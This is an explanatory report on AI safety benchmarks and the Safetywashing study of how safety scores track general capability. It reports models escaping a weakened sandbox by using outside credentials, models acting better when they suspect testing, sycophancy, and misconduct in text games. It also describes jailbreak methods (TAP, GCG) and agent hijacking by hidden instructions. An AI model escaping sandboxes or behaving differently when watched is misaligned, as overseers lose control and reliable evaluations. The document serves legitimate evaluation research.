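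There is a reasonable case for the change, because an actor who speaks false lines is not lying. But some of MASK's scenarios, like the one with the press statement, give the model a job to do, and a large share of the results could depend on whether that counts as role-play. The change also means that xAI's latest scores can't be compared with Anthropic's, which removes one of the main reasons for using a public benchmark.

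Developers that report MASK don't always make it prominent. The MASK result for Mythos Preview is on page 96 of the system card. By contrast, the results table that Anthropic published for Claude Fable 5.2 includes Humanity's Last Exam, on which the model scored 74.2 per cent with tools (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026). An honesty score can still attract attention, as Mashable's headline about Opus 4.7 shows.

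### HarmBench, MACHIAVELLI and ETHICS

Neither the Grok 4.1 card nor the Grok 4.6 card includes the group's other three tests. The omission is informative because xAI reports WMDP, the VCT and a form of MASK, so it knows the group's work and is willing to use it.

xAI does test for the same thing as HarmBench, but by other means. For Grok 4.1 it used its own set of jailbreaks, prompts that try to get round a model's refusals. It also used AgentHarm, a public set of malicious tasks for AI agents, and AgentDojo, which tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent. For Grok 4.6 it added StrongREJECT. Developers evidently want tests of robustness, but HarmBench has competitors, and OpenAI and xAI both chose StrongREJECT.

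Something similar has happened with MACHIAVELLI. Anthropic tests whether its models break rules when doing so would help them succeed, but it wrote the scenarios itself. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 of them, set in a sandbox (a closed computing environment) that Anthropic had weakened on purpose. A model could solve most of the tasks only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5. These scenarios are much closer to how companies use AI agents than a text adventure game is. Like any propensity test, though, this one can mislead if a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, and Mythos 5.2 expressed that suspicion more often than earlier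 Claude models did.

ETHICS has no obvious counterpart in xAI's cards. The Grok 4.6 card's section on behaviour covers honesty and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong), but not moral judgement.

Developers have therefore adopted dangerous-capability tests more than tests of propensity or robustness, with MASK as the main exception. Age explains some of this, since MASK and the VCT date from 2025, MACHIAVELLI from 2023 and ETHICS from 2020. But HarmBench and WMDP came out a month apart in early 2024, and of the two, xAI reports only WMDP.

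### Circuit breakers and unlearning

The use of a training method is harder to track than the use of a test, because the method doesn't produce a score under its own name. The best public evidence is what developers write about how they trained their models. For example, xAI's model card for Grok 4.1 describes training on examples of good responses to harmless and harmful requests, with input filters as an added safeguard. Its card for Grok 4.6 lists supervised fine-tuning (training on examples), reinforcement learning (rewarding good responses), system prompts and filters. Neither card mentions circuit breakers or unlearning.

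xAI's WMDP scores also suggest that it has not used unlearning, which should have lowered them. Grok 4.6 answered 85 to 90 per cent of the questions correctly once xAI had switched off its production safeguards. Switching off a filter gives access to knowledge that the model already has, but it would not bring back knowledge that training had removed. The one way round this would be for xAI to have tested a different version of the model from the one it serves to the public, and the card says that its evaluations used the final version unless stated otherwise.

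Anthropic has adopted an arrangement much like the one Li and colleagues proposed, with one version for the public and another for approved users, but without the unlearning. It offers Claude Fable 5.2 widely, while organisations can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. According to Help Net Security, the two share an underlying model. The difference is that Fable has stricter classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block high-risk requests. An older Claude model then answers those requests instead.

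The public model therefore still contains the knowledge, and someone who gets past the classifier can draw on it. A model that had truly unlearned the material would be of little help to them. Classifiers do have the practical advantage that a company can adjust them without retraining the model. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 blocked about 40 per cent fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, and says the safeguards are just as robust.

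This evidence doesn't rule out that some frontier developers train with circuit breakers. A company could use the method and mention only "safety training", which is a heading in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But the clearest documented use is still Cygnet, a model that the inventors of circuit breakers trained themselves.

The next table sets out the evidence by level of uptake. "Unclear" means that the evidence does not settle the question either way.

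| Tool | Kind | Reported at release | Used in a deployment decision | Built into training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Dangerous-capability test | xAI, Anthropic, probably OpenAI | Anthropic, for CB-1; xAI, for its safety thresholds | Does not apply |
| WMDP | Dangerous-capability test | xAI | xAI, for its safety thresholds | See unlearning |
| MASK | Propensity test | xAI, Anthropic | xAI set a 50% limit, then released a model above it | Unclear; xAI trains for honesty and measures it with MASK |
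| HarmBench | Robustness test | At most two of Stanford HAI's seven models; not xAI | Unclear | Unclear |
| MACHIAVELLI | Propensity test | Not xAI; others unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| ETHICS | Test of moral knowledge | Not xAI; others unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Circuit breakers | Training method | Does not apply | Does not apply | Not in xAI's description of its training; others unclear |
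| Unlearning | Training method | Does not apply | Does not apply | xAI's WMDP scores suggest not; others unclear |

### Internal evaluations

Stanford HAI cautions that the empty cells in its table do not necessarily mean developers are ignoring these risks. Developers run internal evaluations, alignment tests and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. But they rarely publish results on a common set of benchmarks that outsiders could use to compare companies. Anthropic, for example, describes tests of safeguards, honesty and agentic safety in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a much wider range than its three results in Stanford HAI's table suggest.

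An empty cell can therefore mean that the developer never ran the test, ran it but kept the score private, or published the score where Stanford HAI did not find it, as with Grok 4.1. Developers have become less open in general, which makes private use more plausible. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

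Internal evaluations can reveal real problems, and Anthropic has published some unflattering results. In a test of AI agents without production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model. An internal test can also suit a company's own products better than a public one, as the sandbox scenarios do.

Outsiders have to take the results of a developer's private tests on trust, and mistakes can go unnoticed. While testing Grok 4.1, xAI discovered that it had used only the English prompts from its own refusal test for previous model cards, although the test contains several thousand prompts in six languages. The prompts are private, so no outside researcher could have rerun the test and found the mistake.

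The Grok 4.6 card reports that the model resisted jailbreaks better than Grok 4.5 on an internal test but worse on a public one. On xAI's own test, the share of attacks that got help from the model fell from 0.73 per cent for Grok 4.5 to 0.04 per cent for Grok 4.6. On StrongREJECT, it rose from 1.5 to 3.9 per cent. Someone who saw only the internal result would conclude that jailbreaks had almost stopped working. The rates are low on both tests, and the tests use different attacks, so it is hard to say which model is more robust overall.

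Internal tests also change over time. Anthropic's false-premises test measures whether a model corrects a user who assumes something untrue. Anthropic made the test harder for Mythos Preview, so its scores can no longer be compared with those in earlier system cards. The MASK scores of several Claude models, by contrast, appear side by side in the same card.

Independent evaluators could fill some of these gaps, but most concentrate on capability. Stanford HAI names Artificial Analysis, Epoch and Arena as the most influential and finds that they mainly test reasoning, coding, mathematics and work with images. One exception is AILuminate, a safety benchmark on which several leading models earned ratings of "Good" or "Very Good" in normal use, though every model did worse when testers used jailbreaks.

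Some developers also let outside organisations test a model before its release. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. These tests give an independent view of one model, but readers can compare it with a rival only if the testers run the same evaluation on both and publish the scores.

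## Do safety benchmarks track general capability?

A better score on a safety benchmark may show only that a model has become more capable. In their 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues measured how common this problem is. They gave each of several dozen language models a single score for general capability, then checked whether safety benchmarks ranked the models in the same order.

Ren and colleagues published the paper at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Nine of the twelve authors were at the Center for AI Safety, and several had helped write the benchmarks they examined, so the group was partly evaluating its own work. Apart from a few marked exceptions, the figures below come from a longer version of the paper, whose numbers differ somewhat.

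### One score for general capability

The analysis starts with a table with a row for each model and a column for each capability benchmark. The main results use 26 chat models, which their developers had trained to follow instructions, and 12 benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks, MMLU and MATH, are the group's own, so its tests help define what counts as capability. The other ten cover school mathematics (GSM8K), medical exams (MedQA), science questions (ARC Challenge), logic (LogiQA), common sense (PIQA, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and COPA), guessing the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) and a mixture of hard tasks (BIG-Bench Hard).

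Anyone can download the models, which range from half a billion parameters to 180 billion (Falcon 180B). Ren and colleagues left closed models such as GPT-4o out of the main analysis, partly because the probabilities those models assign to each possible answer were difficult to obtain.

They first standardised each benchmark's scores by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. Otherwise, a benchmark with scores from 10 to 90 would count for more than one with scores from 70 to 80.

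They then reduced the twelve columns to one. A simple average would have done this, but they used principal component analysis, which looks for the set of weights that makes the models' totals differ as much as possible. (The weights have a fixed overall size, since otherwise doubling them all would always help.) Totals spread out most when the heavily weighted benchmarks rise and fall together. A benchmark that agrees with the others therefore gets a large weight, and an odd one out gets a small one. This set of weights is the first principal component, $PC_1$. If $B_{ij}$ is the standardised score of model $i$ on benchmark $j$, and $w_j$ is the weight on that benchmark, then

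$$\text{Capabilities score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} B_{ij}\,w_j$$

A single score can capture most of the variation across the twelve benchmarks. For the chat models, the first principal component accounts for 70.8 per cent of it. If the benchmarks were uncorrelated, the figure would be much closer to 8 per cent. So a model that does well on one of these tests usually does well on the rest. For 27 base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions, the figure is 78.3 per cent. In the conference version, Ren and colleagues explain that they derived the weights from how the benchmarks ranked the models, not from the raw scores, so that a single extreme result could not distort them.

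The most capable chat model, Mixtral 8x22B Instruct, scored 4.85, and the least capable, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, scored −7.56. Zero is the group average, so a score only shows how a model compares with the others in the group. Larger models generally scored higher, with exceptions such as Llama-3 8B Instruct, which scored 1.10 while the much larger Qwen1.5-72B-Chat scored 0.76. The scores are also closely correlated with the computing power used in training.

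### Comparing two rankings

The next step uses Spearman's rank correlation, which ignores how far apart two models' scores are and considers only their order. Suppose that five models come first, second, third, fourth and fifth on capability, and second, first, third, fifth and fourth on a safety benchmark. Four of them have moved by one place, so the squared differences in rank, $d_i^2$, add up to 4. With $n = 5$ models and no ties,

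$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{5 \times 24} = 0.8$$

The capabilities correlation of a safety benchmark is the rank correlation between its scores and the capabilities scores. Ren and colleagues would write a correlation of 0.8 as 80 per cent. Identical rankings give 100 per cent, exactly reversed rankings give −100 per cent, and unrelated rankings give a figure near zero.

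Before comparing the rankings, the researchers reversed some safety scores so that higher always means safer. On jailbreak tests, for instance, they counted failed attacks. A high positive correlation between capability and safety scores therefore means that more capable models also tend to score as safer, and a developer could raise its safety score just by building a more capable model. If the correlation is near zero, capability is a poor guide to the safety score, and if it is negative, more capable models tend to score as less safe.

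Ren and colleagues offer two comparisons for judging whether a correlation is high. The mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American university entrance exams that test much the same skills, correlate at 81.5 per cent. Correlations between pairs of capability benchmarks average 67.5 per cent, with a standard deviation of 14.3. They treat any correlation below 40 per cent as low.

The 67.5 per cent figure is a slightly low threshold for calling a safety benchmark entangled with capability. It compares one benchmark with another, whereas the capabilities score combines twelve, which evens out their quirks and tends to produce higher correlations. A closer comparison is each of the twelve benchmarks' correlation with the combined score, which ranges from 61.5 per cent for MATH to 89.7 per cent for MedQA, with MMLU at 83.2 and an average of 83. These correlations are a little inflated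 because each benchmark is part of the combined score. Still, a safety benchmark with a correlation of around 80 per cent tracks general capability about as closely as a typical capability benchmark does.

### The results

The table gives the results for chat models. For the two calibration measures, Ren and colleagues used accuracy on MMLU instead of the capabilities score.

| Area | Benchmark or measure | What a higher score means | Correlation with capability (%) |
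|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with preferences | MT-Bench | Better answers in conversation, according to a language model | 78.7 |
| Alignment with preferences | Chatbot Arena | More wins in blind votes by users | 62.1 |
| Scalable oversight | GPQA | More correct answers to expert science questions | 77.7 |
| Scalable oversight | QuALITY | More correct answers about long passages | 88.8 |
| Machine ethics | ETHICS | More correct predictions of moral judgements | 82.2 |
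| Machine ethics | MACHIAVELLI | Less harmful conduct in text adventure games | −49.9 |
| Machine ethics | Sycophancy | Less repeating of the user's own view | −66.8 |
| Bias | BBQ Ambiguous | Fewer stereotyped answers when the text leaves the question open | −37.3 |
| Bias | CrowS-Pairs | Less preference for stereotyped sentences | 28.5 |
| Bias | Discrim-Eval | Smaller gaps between groups in decisions such as loans | 33.2 |
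| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Fewer common misconceptions | 81.2 |
| Calibration | Brier score | Confidence closer to the outcome of each answer | 95.5 |
| Calibration | RMS calibration error | Confidence closer to the overall rate of correct answers | 20.1 |
| Altered or tricky text | ANLI | More correct answers to questions written to fool models | 81.5 |
| Altered or tricky text | AdvGLUE | More correct answers despite typos and rewording | 65.5 |
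| Altered or tricky text | AdvGLUE++ | The same, with stronger attacks | 45.8 |
| Jailbreaks | Human-written prompts | More failed attacks | −31.4 |
| Jailbreaks | TAP | More failed attacks | −42.8 |
| Jailbreaks | GCG | More failed attacks | −28.4 |
| Hazardous knowledge | WMDP, biosecurity | Less knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined are closely tied to general capability. This fits the table, where ten of the twenty rows have a positive correlation above 40 per cent. The share would be ten out of eighteen if the three jailbreak attacks, which all run on HarmBench, counted as one test. In its newsletter at the end of 2024, the Center for AI Safety put the finding more strongly, saying that "most" language-model benchmarks, including safety ones, are highly correlated with general capability.

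Later studies suggest a more complicated relationship. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found that safety benchmarks agree with one another less than capability benchmarks do, and *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found both positive and negative correlations among tests of AI agents.

Some of the high figures are unsurprising. Researchers often class MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena as tests of alignment, meaning how well a system does what its operators want. Operators mostly want good answers, and more capable models give better ones. Zou and colleagues had used MT-Bench to check that circuit breakers left general ability intact, but another of the group's papers treated it as a safety benchmark.

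Ren and colleagues classify GPQA differently in the two versions of *Safetywashing*. The longer version treats it as a safety benchmark and finds that it tracks capability, while the conference version includes it among the fourteen benchmarks that make up the capabilities score. Neither classification matches GPQA's original purpose in research on supervision.

### Moral knowledge and moral conduct

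Hendrycks and his colleagues created ETHICS, but it fails the test they set. Its correlation with the capabilities score is 82.2 per cent, about the same as MMLU's and much higher than MATH's. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this, and list ETHICS first among the benchmarks on which a developer can raise the score just by making the model more capable.

Across the five parts of ETHICS, the correlation with capability is 75.0 per cent for well-being, 73.5 for virtue, 69.3 for common sense, 50.9 for justice and 38.8 for duty, which is just low enough to count as a low correlation. The five parts combined have a higher correlation than any one alone, perhaps because pooling them cancels out some of the noise. This also means that a low correlation is weaker evidence than a high one. In the conference version, Ren and colleagues say that a low correlation may indicate a flaw in the benchmark, such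 as too little data to detect small changes, rather than that it measures something separate from capability.

The tests of conduct gave the opposite result, with safety scores falling as capability rose. More capable chat models were more sycophantic, with a correlation of −66.8 per cent, and base models showed almost the same trend. On MACHIAVELLI, more capable models behaved worse, with correlations of about −46 to −53 per cent for three kinds of misconduct. So the models that best predicted what people consider wrong did not behave best. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of ethical knowledge are more likely to track capability than tests of propensity, but warn against assuming this of a new benchmark without measuring it.

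The MACHIAVELLI result is weak evidence that capability makes conduct worse. The scores barely differed between models, and a rank correlation can be large even when the differences behind it are tiny. The conference version reports the correlation with the opposite sign, at about 50 per cent. *PropensityBench* (2025), a newer test of conduct, found almost no correlation between capability and safety (about 0.10).

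Ren and colleagues partly allow for small differences by considering slope, which is how steeply a safety score rises with capability. A developer has much to advertise on a benchmark only if the correlation and the slope are both high, as they are for ETHICS. The paper gives few details about how slope was calculated, and a reader of its online summary, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, suggested instead reporting how much scores vary across models. That would be easier to understand, and the size of the variation matters because developers are unlikely to advertise a gain of half a point.

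### Truthfulness

TruthfulQA has 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, and researchers often use it in work on truthfulness and deception. The standard version is multiple choice. Its 81.2 per cent correlation with general capability suggests that, for chat models at least, it mostly measures whether a model knows the right answer. Ren and colleagues say it appears to be a "rebrand for accuracy". The correlation was also high for base models, at 69.7 per cent, even though they imitate text from the internet, misconceptions included.

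In another version of the test, the model writes a sentence or two, and a second model judges them. The correlation with general capability then depends heavily on the scoring rule. If answers only have to be true, the correlation for chat models is 32.8 per cent. A model can do well under that rule by replying "I have no comment", which takes little knowledge. If the score also counts whether the answers are informative, the correlation rises to 72.9 per cent. The second rule makes more sense for a useful assistant, but it makes the test partly a measure of capability again.

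Ren and colleagues recommend measuring honesty or calibration separately from accuracy. Results for hallucinations, statements that a model makes up, were mixed. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise hallucinations, chat models' scores had a correlation with general capability that ranged from 18 per cent for question answering to 89 per cent for dialogue.

### Resistance to attack

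Two tests of robustness, ANLI and AdvGLUE, both have correlations with general capability well above 40 per cent. For ANLI, people wrote questions that fooled the leading models of the time. AdvGLUE adds typos, rephrased sentences and irrelevant text to GLUE, an older set of language tasks. The unaltered GLUE tasks have a correlation of 61.7 per cent and AdvGLUE has one of 65.5 per cent, so the changes made the questions harder without making the test measure something different.

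Image tests show the same split. Hendrycks, Basart, Steinhardt and Song, who also worked on ETHICS, helped create ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that image classifiers often mislabel. Scores on ImageNet-A have a 97.9 per cent correlation with ordinary image accuracy, so it has the same problem as ETHICS. Scores on a test that adjusts pixels to mislead each model have a correlation of −41.8 per cent.

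The jailbreak tests resemble that attack more than they resemble ANLI. Ren and colleagues used 1,405 prompts that people had written and shared, plus two automated methods. In TAP, one language model keeps revising its prompts to get past another. GCG adds a string of characters that an algorithm has optimised to produce a harmful reply. More capable chat models resisted all three slightly less well, although most of the correlations were weaker than 40 per cent.

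The relationship was much stronger for base models, at −79.2 per cent for the human-written prompts compared with −31.4 per cent for chat models. Base models have not been trained to refuse, so more capable ones are likely to be better at giving attackers what they ask for. Training chat models to refuse weakened that link. On the part of CyberSecEval 2 that measures whether a model refuses to help with cyberattacks, it reversed the direction, from −19.6 per cent for base models to 40.4 per cent for chat models.

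Ren and colleagues use robustness to argue against relying on intuition when choosing research topics. One plausible argument is that robustness might be separate from intelligence, just as tolerating poison well doesn't make a person cleverer. Another is that a superintelligent system might by definition not fall for simple tricks, in which case the problem would solve itself. The measurements support the first argument for jailbreaks and the second for ANLI, but researchers could not have predicted this from the arguments.

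They also call alignment theory, the tradition of reasoning from abstract arguments about future AI, a "counterproductive paradigm" for guiding safety research on machine learning. Their results don't support a claim that strong. They skip the arguments about hazardous knowledge because its negative correlation with general capability is obvious without them, so intuition evidently works in some cases.

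### Hazardous knowledge

WMDP tracks general capability closely, with correlations of −87.5 per cent for biology, −86.0 for cybersecurity and −81.1 for chemistry. These are as large as the correlation for ETHICS, and they are negative only because Ren and colleagues inverted the score so that models that know less about hazardous topics count as safer. When models earn marks for correct answers, as is usual, WMDP scores rise with capability like scores on any other test of knowledge.

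The inverted score is still hard to use for safetywashing, because it gets worse as models become more capable. A developer has to do something specific to improve it, such as removing the knowledge. Training a less capable model would also improve the score, so Li and colleagues checked that MMLU scores held up after unlearning.

WMDP is also the main reason Ren and colleagues reject the idea that capability is a "rising tide" that makes every aspect of a model safer. A more capable model may repeat fewer misconceptions but also contain more knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. A developer that reported only the first change would give a misleading impression of the risk, even if the score was accurate.

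### A worked example: calibration

A well-calibrated model's confidence matches how often it is right, so a user can tell which answers need checking. For example, about 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are right. Two common measures of calibration had very different correlations with general capability, 95.5 and 20.1 per cent, even though both are meant to capture the same property.

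In its simplest form, the Brier score is the average squared difference between the model's confidence in each answer and that answer's correctness, counted as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The RMS (root mean square) calibration error groups answers by confidence, then compares each group's confidence with the share of its answers that were right. Lower is better for both.

Suppose that model A is always 60 per cent confident and is right 60 per cent of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, so its calibration error is 0. Its Brier score is

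$$0.6 \times (1-0.6)^2 + 0.4 \times (0-0.6)^2 = 0.24$$

Model B is always 99 per cent confident but is right only 90 per cent of the time. It makes ten times as many mistakes as its confidence implies, and its calibration error is $0.99 - 0.90 = 0.09$. Its Brier score is

$$0.9 \times (1-0.99)^2 + 0.1 \times (0-0.99)^2 \approx 0.098$$

B has the better Brier score by a wide margin, although it is the worse calibrated of the two. The reason is that the Brier score is the sum of two parts. If $c$ is the model's confidence and $p$ is the share of answers at that confidence that are right, then

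$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(p-c)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[p(1-p)\big]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

The first part is the square of the calibration error. The second part, called refinement, shrinks as a model gets nearly all its answers right. For A the two parts are 0 and 0.24, and for B they are 0.0081 and 0.09. B's advantage in refinement is nearly twenty times as large as its disadvantage in calibration.

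The same thing happened with real models. After Ren and colleagues reversed both measures so that higher meant safer, the Brier score ranked chat models almost exactly as accuracy did, while calibration error was only weakly related to accuracy. Results for image classifiers were similar, with correlations of 98.5 per cent for the Brier score and 15.2 per cent for calibration error. The Brier score can still help compare calibration methods on a single model, because the model's accuracy stays much the same. Across models of different ability, it mostly shows which is more accurate.

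Calibration error is not completely independent of accuracy either. Its correlation with capability was 38.6 per cent on MedQA and 47.9 per cent on PIQA, the second of which is above the paper's threshold for a low correlation. But calibration error also depends on things other than capability. It was 11.5 per cent higher on average in chat models than in base models, so training models to follow instructions seems to have made their confidence less reliable. In the conference version, Ren and colleagues report that temperature tuning, a simple adjustment to a model's confidence, cut the average error from 39 to 18 per cent and helped models of all abilities about equally. This is an example of differential progress, meaning an improvement in safety beyond what greater capability would bring by default.

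### How capability gains come to count as safety

Ren and colleagues describe three ways safetywashing arises, none of which requires anyone to lie. First, people tend to accept work as safety research if it comes from a safety team or a well-known safety researcher, even when a different group could have published it as ordinary capability research. Second, a company under pressure from the public or regulators can look responsible by reporting safety scores that were going to rise anyway. Third, researchers have a reason to describe their work in terms of safety when they apply for grants from funders who care about safety.

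All three are plausible, but the correlations don't show how often any of them happens. A company might report TruthfulQA because it wants good publicity, or because its staff believe the test measures truthfulness. The point about association also applies to the authors. Hendrycks is one of the best-known safety researchers, and the title of the ETHICS paper, *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, presents it as safety work.

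Benchmark creators sometimes try to prevent misuse with rules, such as comparing safety methods only on the same model, but Ren and colleagues argue that such rules rarely last. An early test of image classifiers on blurred or otherwise damaged pictures included a measure that adjusted for general accuracy, but later researchers switched to measures that didn't. Similarly, developers have reported the half of BBQ that works mainly as a reading test. Once a benchmark becomes popular, the easiest way to get a better score is to use a more capable model. It is safer to design the benchmark so that a more capable model doesn't score much better, for example by using calibration error instead of the Brier score.

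### What the researchers recommended

Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who introduces a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. They also recommend that new benchmarks target safety properties that don't simply improve as models become more capable, and that developers not claim a model is safer unless they have made differential progress. Developers should also recheck old benchmarks as training methods change, since the figures for base and chat models show that training can alter a correlation.

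The conference version makes only two recommendations. Ren and colleagues advise researchers to work on safety benchmarks whose scores have a low correlation with general capabilities, and to look for safety methods that raise that correlation. These recommendations are compatible because they apply at different stages. A low correlation identifies a safety problem that greater capability alone will not fix. If a new training method then makes more capable models safer in that respect, later models will improve without further work, and researchers can move on to another problem. Training models to refuse to help with cyberattacks is a partial example.

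On this view, a high correlation can be good news. If a benchmark measures a safety property and scores rise with capability, work on making models more capable may largely solve the problem, and safety researchers can spend their limited time and money on other problems. But the benchmark may fail to capture the property. A perfect score on ETHICS, for example, would not mean that a model behaves well.

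Correlations can also change as models improve. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* notes that TruthfulQA seemed less closely related to capability in weaker models, and suggests that sycophancy may follow the same pattern. The paper says its analysis is about tests that researchers try to improve their scores on, not diagnostic tests, which show whether a model has reached some threshold. A developer deciding whether a model knows too much biology to release without extra safeguards may need a test whose scores rise with capability.

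With MASK, the next year, the group followed its own advice to measure honesty separately from accuracy.

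## How far can the 2024 analysis be trusted?

In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues draw conclusions about safety research in general from correlations across whole models, all of which date from 2024 or earlier. Critics have questioned several of those conclusions, and other researchers have since tested newer models on more benchmarks.

### One model or many

A correlation across models doesn't show that a particular safety method only adds capability. Suppose a researcher retrains one model, and its ETHICS score rises while its MMLU score stays the same. The model has become better at predicting moral judgements without gaining general knowledge, even though the two scores usually rise together across models.

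Ren and colleagues reply that rules about keeping the model fixed rarely last, except in research on recognising inputs unlike anything in the training data.

The 2024 analysis's best example is the unambiguous half of the bias benchmark BBQ, which mainly tests reading. BBQ's creators included these questions as a contrast to the ambiguous ones, and their capabilities correlation is 76.8 per cent, but Google DeepMind reported the results as a safety metric. In September 2026, Meera Desai and colleagues noted in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that accuracy on BBQ is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases.

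The reply is therefore convincing for developers' announcements, which compare a new model with older or rival ones. It is less convincing for research papers that control for capability, as Li and colleagues did by checking MMLU scores after unlearning. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, also reports that training for safe behaviour reduced agents' vulnerability much more than greater general capability would predict.

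### Did capability cause the higher scores?

Newer models tend to be more capable, and their developers have probably also done more safety work on them. A safety score could therefore rise with capability even if capability did nothing to improve it. A reader, shash42, raised this problem in a comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the authors' online summary. The reader also noted that if developers removed hazardous knowledge from their best models, WMDP's correlation with capability would turn positive without any change to the test. Someone could also lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing models that had received extra safety training.

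One of the authors, posting as adamk, largely agreed. In adamk's account, the correlations are not evidence of cause, and the authors don't claim that they will persist in more capable models or in models with new safety training. The correlations make most sense within one class of models, or even one family. But adamk defended them as a practical starting point for identifying which safety problems will remain as models improve.

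The paper's advice to researchers depends on its correlations continuing to hold, so the admission that they may not is a large concession. It is risky to stop working on a problem because of a correlation that may not persist.

The results for base models address part of the objection, since those models have not been trained to refuse requests. Among them, TruthfulQA scores still tracked capability, MT-Bench scores had a 64.2 per cent correlation with it, and Ren and colleagues report in the conference version that correlations for ETHICS were also high. Differences in safety training are unlikely to explain these results, but they matter much more for refusals. When testers asked for harmful content without a jailbreak, more capable base models tended to resist less. The correlation between capability and resistance was −51 per cent for base models and 8 per cent for chat models.

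### Problems that shrink as models improve

A safety property that improves with capability may still matter. A chatbot that repeats medical misconceptions can harm people today even if next year's version no longer does. A high correlation also doesn't show how fast a problem is shrinking. If five models, from least to most capable, score 51, 52, 53, 54 and 55 per cent on a safety test, the correlation between capability and safety is 100 per cent, but the best model still fails nearly half the time.

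Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to spend their limited time elsewhere and leave such properties to ordinary progress, but they don't deny that the properties matter. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) had already argued in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that safety researchers should try to improve safety relative to capability. They thought a method that leaves this balance unchanged has an unclear effect on overall safety, because greater capability can help or harm it.

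This is a reasonable way for a funder to choose between research projects, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how often that model fails. A forecast that a later model will do better is little help.

The paper's abstract goes further and defines AI safety, for machine-learning research, as a set of goals that are "empirically separable from generic capabilities advancements". By that definition, a problem stops being a subject for safety research once ordinary progress is solving it. Ren and colleagues accept this and say that the list of safety properties changes over time. The definition works better as a rule for setting priorities, because a harm is still just as much a safety matter when it is easy to fix.

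### Reversing the score on WMDP

Raw accuracy on WMDP correlates with capability about as strongly as accuracy on ETHICS does, yet Ren and colleagues conclude that ETHICS is open to safetywashing and WMDP generally is not. Their conclusions about the two benchmarks differ only because they reverse WMDP's score.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason for reversing scores like this. A safety benchmark involves a judgement about harm as well as a measurement of performance. GPT-5 is far more capable than GPT-2, but it may be less safe because it can produce harmful material, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 could not.

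The sign of a benchmark's correlation with general capability shows whether more capable models get better safety scores by default, and on WMDP they don't. The size of the correlation, whatever its sign, shows how far the benchmark measures something other than general capability. WMDP does badly on this point because its correlation is large. Desai and colleagues ignore the sign when they test whether a benchmark measures what its label claims, as is standard in the social sciences.

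WMDP gives little extra information about an ordinary model whose general capability is known. It is more informative when a model scores much lower than expected for its general capability, for example after unlearning.

### Failures that a low correlation can hide

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. A benchmark that gave every model a random score would have a correlation near zero.

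Yu and colleagues looked for other faults in 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 of them (81 per cent) test only for risks that researchers already understand, for example with a fixed list of jailbreak prompts. A model could pass every such test and still fail in a way nobody had anticipated. They also found that 166 (79 per cent) rely mainly or entirely on the share of answers that pass or fail, so a rude reply and a recipe for poison count as equal failures. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their thresholds.

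Even an accurate failure rate is not a measure of harm, because users make some kinds of request far more often than others. Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction:

$$\text{calibrated frequency} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{share of real requests}$$

They apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, using a public collection of real conversations to estimate how common each kind of request is. The model refused 97.8 per cent of test requests about self-harm and 84.8 per cent of those for sexual content. Requests about self-harm made up 0.05 per cent of real use and requests for sexual content 5.93 per cent. The formula gives

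$$0.022 \times 0.0005 \approx 0.00001 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.152 \times 0.0593 \approx 0.009$$

By this estimate, the model would comply with a request for sexual content about 800 times as often as with one about self-harm, although its refusal rates for the two differ by only 13 points. (Yu and colleagues print 0.0012 for sexual content, which doesn't match their formula.) The correction still leaves out severity, and one harmful answer about self-harm could matter more than many answers with sexual content.

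### A slightly different set of models

The conference version of *Safetywashing* used 22 chat models instead of 26 and a somewhat different set of capability benchmarks. Ren and colleagues say there that the correlations "depend on the set of models used", and comparing the two versions shows how much the figures can change.

| Benchmark | Longer version, 26 chat models (%) | Conference version, 22 chat models (%) |
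|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | 82.2 | 80 |
| AdvGLUE | 65.5 | 68 |
| AdvGLUE++ | 45.8 | 58 |
| Discrim-Eval | 33.2 | 40 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 28.5 | 18 |
| BBQ Ambiguous | −37.3 | 29 |

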